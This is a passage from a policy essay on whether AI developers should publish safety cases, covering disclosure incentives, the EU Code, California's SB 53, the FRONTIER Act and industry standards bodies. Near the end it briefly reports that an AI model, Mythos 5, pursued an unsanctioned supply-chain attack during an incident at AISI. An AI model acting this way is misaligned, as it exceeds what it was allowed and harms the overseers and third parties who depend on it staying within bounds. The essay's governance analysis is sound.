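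In the same report, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that warnings about future catastrophes turn attention away from harms that already exist, such as the military use of AI to kill people. A published safety case could do this too, since the company is free to choose which dangers to argue about and can write at length about the ones that make it look responsible. Williams and Freund found an example of this freedom in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which removed radiological and nuclear risks from its categories, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why.

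Anthropic replied to the suspicion by saying that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that people want to know that companies are developing AI safely. OpenAI's answer is stronger because pausing training is a much greater sacrifice than calling for regulation. A company may also favour regulation because it expects to cope with the rules better than its rivals.

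A commercial motive doesn't make a safety argument wrong. In Milgrom's model, a salesman who cares only about his commission still tells the buyer everything, because the buyer can check what he says and notices what he leaves out. Critics would therefore do better to ask whether readers can check a particular report and notice its omissions than to ask why the company wrote it.

The bad news a company publishes is also informative. In August, three months before its shares began trading, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment and disclosed the missing bioweapon filters. A report written purely as advertising would have left both out. Anthropic's policy set a six-month limit that required it to publish a report by then, but it had amended the policy several times that year and could have tried to loosen the deadline.

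## Laws and industry rules that require disclosure

Anthropic publishes its risk reports because of its own policy, which it can amend. A law is harder to avoid. In addition, a developer that takes time over its safety cases may lose business to rivals that don't, and a law could solve this problem, which one company can't solve alone.

### Why a company may not want to go first

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to publish their safety cases. If neither publishes, each earns 10. Publishing costs a company 1. Each published case is worth 1 to both companies, because they can learn from it and because an accident at either would turn the public against both. But a company that publishes alone loses 3 to its rival, which releases its models sooner and reads the other's secrets. A's earnings come first:

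| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 11, 11 | 7, 14 |
| A stays silent | 14, 7 | 10, 10 |

A earns 3 more by staying silent, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay silent and earn 10. If a rule required both to publish, each would earn 11.

With other payoffs the problem can disappear. Let *c* be the cost of publishing, *s* the business a company loses by publishing alone, and *h* the value of each published case to each company. The companies need a rule only if

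$$\frac{c}{2} < h < c + s$$

With the numbers above, the companies need a rule and gain from it only if *h* is between 0.5 and 4. If *h* is above 4, each company publishes without a rule. If it is below 0.5, both lose money even when everyone publishes, so they will oppose a rule, though the public may still want one.

Two companies that face this choice repeatedly may also keep publishing without a law. If A stops publishing while B continues, A gains 3 once. If B then stops too, A loses 1 in every later round, which cancels the gain after three rounds, or about a year at two to four reports a year. Publication suits this kind of informal understanding because each company can easily see whether the other is still publishing.

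The size of *s* depends on what the rule requires. In the earlier example, publishing a finished case takes three person-months. The developer is unlikely to lose many customers by publishing, though it might reveal a valuable secret. Holding back a model until a reviewer accepts its safety case could cost tens of millions of dollars a week. The argument for a common rule is therefore much stronger if the rule restricts when a company may release a model than if it only requires publishing documents.

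According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI acknowledged that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company wants common standards so that developers who put safety first don't fall behind. Reports of its argument give no figure for the disadvantage.

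### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

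California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar. The last column of the table covers the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
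|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes what | Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model | Large developers write a framework, and all frontier developers write a report on each new model | Large developers write a framework and report incidents | As in California, plus a yearly audit for large developers |
| Argument or description | Argument that the risk is acceptable | Description | Description | Description, with an outside judgement for the largest developers |
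| Who reads more than the public | The EU's AI Office | The state's emergency office, which gets summaries of risks from internal use | A new state oversight office | Licensed outside verifiers |
| What becomes public | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | The framework and model reports, redacted | The framework, redacted | The framework, model reports and audit report, redacted |
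| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Main duties a year after enactment |

Illinois has a frontier safety law too, SB 315, which Trahan's office groups with the Californian and New York laws.

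Only the EU Code requires developers to write something close to a safety case. In the model report, the developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

California requires large developers to publish more than the EU does. For each new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far they used outside evaluators. They don't have to explain why those results make the model safe enough. The EU requires that argument, but only the AI Office sees it, so a developer can comply with both sets of rules without publishing a safety case.

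SB 53 makes published claims easier to believe because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, so readers know that something is missing. Milgrom's argument that readers will infer bad news from a company's silence requires both that they can believe what it publishes and that they know when it is withholding something.

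For a company with $81 billion of annual turnover, a 3% fine is about $2.4 billion, compared with California's $1 million. Fines as small as California's might still be enough to enforce a duty to publish, though they couldn't enforce a duty to delay a release. If California required safety cases, a developer that withheld four of them would risk $4 million in fines, while the earlier example assumed that publishing four would cost $3 million a year. The developer would expect to save money by withholding them only if it thought the chance of a fine was below 75%.

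### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how a developer can meet California's and the EU's requirements with one set of documents. Each model in the framework's scope gets a "Safety and Security Model Report", which also serves as the transparency report under the Californian law. OpenAI's American company is responsible for compliance in the US, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible in the EU.

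Before deploying a model, OpenAI tests whether it has reached a new risk tier. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what users could get the model to do. If OpenAI can't rule out that the model has reached a new tier, it may treat the model as if it has.

OpenAI then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company doesn't release the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If it is, the company documents why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. This has the main parts of a safety case. The top claim is that the risk is acceptable, the tests and safeguards are the evidence, and the documented conditions are potential defeaters.

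OpenAI also promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when it launches a model, but not the justification itself. The framework doesn't specify how long the justification must be or require an outsider to try to refute it. A paragraph that repeated the test results might meet the framework's wording, though the AI Office might not accept it.

OpenAI updates a report when it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been seriously undermined, for instance after further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also checks every six months whether the report needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. These exceptions avoid much unnecessary paperwork,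 but the second means that the report on a model people are still using can stay out of date because the company is about to release a more capable one.

The EU duty may weaken Clymer's claim that the writing is the main barrier to publication. If OpenAI's justifications are thorough, the company already does much of that writing, and the remaining barriers are mostly redaction and legal exposure. If they are thin, a full safety case would still take a lot of extra work. Outsiders can't tell how thorough the justifications are because OpenAI doesn't publish them.

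### What compliance costs

No government appears to have published an estimate of what these rules cost a frontier developer. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimate covered systems such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal didn't yet have rules for general-purpose models, and neither the amounts nor their share of the system's value applies to a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

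The labour formula gives a rough estimate instead. In the earlier example, a company that writes and publishes four safety cases a year needs 84 person-months of work, or seven full-time staff, which costs $7 million at $1 million each. If a law required this of five developers, together they would spend $35 million a year. They already do some of this work for the EU, so the added cost would be smaller, unless the law also required outside reviews as thorough as those for a new nuclear reactor.

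### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would set different duties for three sizes of developer. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

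The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, and the company must publish the audit report with redactions. This audit would fill the gap that Mowshowitz noticed in OpenAI's outside assessments. But a company with an undemanding framework would pass more easily, so the audit's value would depend heavily on the minimum requirements that the Department of Commerce sets.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation. The department would license these organisations, which could read unredacted material at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The developer wouldn't have to write a safety case, but it would probably write something similar to persuade the verifier.

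Under the text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to produce cures for several diseases could therefore pass with a much higher risk than the illustrative limit of one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues used. The people who benefit may not be those who bear the risk.

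The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to look for faults. A verifier loses its licence if a model it verified fails to meet the standard, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out. Missing a problem could therefore end a verifier's business. To protect their licences, verifiers might list every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports less useful.

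Trahan's office describes a duty to publish the compliance audit, but not the verifier's assessment. The bill provides for redactions in both, so some of the assessment might also become public. As it stands, the bill would mainly strengthen private review.

The bill also doesn't require a developer to prove that its model is safe before releasing it. If the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can restrict the model for up to 45 days provisionally, or 90 days under a final order. The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, whereas under a strict safety-case regime the developer would have to show that the model was safe enough to stay in use. One advantage of the bill is that a verifier would already have seen the developer's records, so the government would have some information to start from.

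Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day they introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico.

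The July version of the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors aimed it at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

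Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may help a stricter bill, but Donald Trump would have to sign it and has opposed AI guardrails. A bill not passed before the new session starts must be reintroduced. Even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor wouldn't apply until mid-2028.

### Proposals for public safety cases and shared limits

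The most direct proposal for publishing safety cases predates these laws. In October 2024, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed an earlier Californian AI safety bill, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called on companies to share their safety cases as one of several transparency measures. The two disagree about how much governments should regulate AI, which suggests that people who would not agree on licensing can still support transparency. No law has adopted this part of their proposal.

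OpenAI's most recent proposal would set industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal on November 30, 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. Demonstrating these safeguards would amount to making a safety case, but neither report of the proposal says who would judge the safety case or whether the public could read it.

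The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this on November 22 and published some of the company's own figures, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes. The figures are logarithms, and lower is better:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct next token |
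|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The last column assumes natural logarithms and gives a geometric average. The gap between GPT-4 and a model that solves open mathematics problems looks small in these figures, so a shared limit would need very precise measurement.

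Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers test on different texts, and a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without its perplexity falling. OpenAI's figures come from its private codebase, so outsiders can't check them. If all developers tested on the same texts, perplexity might still be used to decide when one owes the others a safety case. It can't replace the safety case, because it measures a model's capability, not how well the safeguards work.

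Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, as Pachocki admitted. The company was evidently willing to reveal commercially sensitive information when it thought this would help shared standards. But no other developer was reported to have agreed to the proposal.

OpenAI's position on compulsory review is also less clear than the November post suggests. In a September proposal for international technical standards, it said the standards should not automatically create licensing, approval requirements or mandatory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A company can hold both views, for instance if it wants developers to enforce the thresholds among themselves, but then a developer that crossed a threshold without showing anyone its safeguards would face no legal penalty.

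### Voluntary outside review

The most advanced voluntary measure is placing outside evaluators inside the companies. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them permanent, employee-level access, whether or not its rivals did the same. OpenAI's pilots are shorter and narrower. An evaluator with an employee's access could read an unpublished safety case and ask its authors about it, but whether the public learns anything depends on the evaluator's contract with the company.

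On September 29, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. From that description, the public would see an auditor's findings only if the company chose to release them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They modelled their plan on FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. The law generally requires brokers who deal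 with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it, whereas the AI companies plan to start without government oversight.

The Chinese journalist Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the authority's planned tasks, based on The Information's reporting:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how companies report safety and security incidents
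- spelling out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises
- accrediting auditors

Incident reports might become public, but nothing on the list requires a company to publish a safety case. The third task could still matter a lot, because several companies have promised some kind of internal argument for safety. A common format would let a reviewer compare those arguments and reduce the set-up work each company now does for itself.

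The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that in late September the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They hadn't settled who would have to join or whether the authority would test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products. Without Meta, the members would still have a competitor that avoids the cost of following their rules.

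Governments can also publish voluntary advice that later becomes legally binding. On October 12, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out its view of the emerging challenges for frontier AI organisations. AISI isn't a regulator and can't make companies follow its advice. But the FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to incorporate widely accepted best practices into their published frameworks. If safety cases became widely accepted as best practice, such a law could make them hard to avoid.

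### Objections to compulsory safety cases

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. The $7 million for four published cases is about 0.009% of Anthropic's October revenue run rate. For a developer that just reaches the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, it is 2% of the roughly $333 million the developer spends on AI each year. Such a company would probably release fewer models, though. For one published case a year, the formula gives 30 person-months, or $2.5 million, which is less than 1% of its AI spending.

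Lawmakers can reduce the burden further by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties, as the FRONTIER Act does. But a small company can have a dangerous model, especially if training becomes cheaper. Because the bill measures size by money as well as computing, a company with little revenue could train a very capable model and be required to publish only a transparency report.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argues that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead, because they would set the rules for everyone else, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. His objection applies most strongly to the planned standards authority, which three of those developers are designing. Li reports that some people in the industry also fear the authority could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

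Gomez's objection is weaker against a duty to publish, because newcomers can read the leaders' safety cases and copy their methods, which makes it cheaper to catch up. If the leaders wanted a rule that protected their position, they would probably prefer private reviews, which are expensive for newcomers and don't show them the leaders' methods. A legislature can also write the rule itself, although the leaders will lobby it. OpenAI, for instance, supports the FRONTIER Act.

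Lawyers have warned that coordination between the big developers could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output under antitrust law. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September the proposal had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill.

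The warning applies mainly to agreements to slow down or hold back products, such as OpenAI's proposed thresholds. An agreement to publish safety cases would be much easier to defend, since it doesn't limit what anyone sells and customers can read the same documents as competitors. If a law requires publication, the companies don't need an agreement.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares the FRONTIER Act to a bridge inspection system in which only three firms qualify as inspectors and each appointment takes nine months. A shortage of reviewers that severe could block new companies as effectively as a ban. The example is hypothetical, but the worry is realistic, given how long METR took to review single chapters of Anthropic's August report.

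Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes independent verification, replies that licensed verifiers would compete and improve their methods. That could happen over several years, if companies pay well enough to attract people. But the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, where most of the experts work. The planned standards authority shows how small the field is. Li reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on the authority's list of possible scientific advisers, though the companies hadn't yet approached everyone on it.

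Government reviews, which Representative Josh Gottheimer wants for the most advanced models, would face the same shortage. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt whether the federal centre that tests AI models has enough expertise and money. Reviewing powerful models is also risky. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in an incident at the institute.

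The shortage of reviewers is a good reason to phase in compulsory review, starting with the few largest developers. It is also a reason to require publication, because unpaid outsiders can then do some of the checking. They can't see the redacted parts, but they could have caught many of the problems in reasoning and wording that METR found.

Clymer considers the term "safety case" a political liability in the United States. He may be right, since Trump has dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", and a phrase from British safety regulation won't win over people who already suspect that safety rules hold back American companies. But lawmakers could require developers to publish their reasons for believing that a model is safe enough without using the term. The EU Code calls for a justification in a "model report", and the FRONTIER Act calls for an "assessment" from a verifier.
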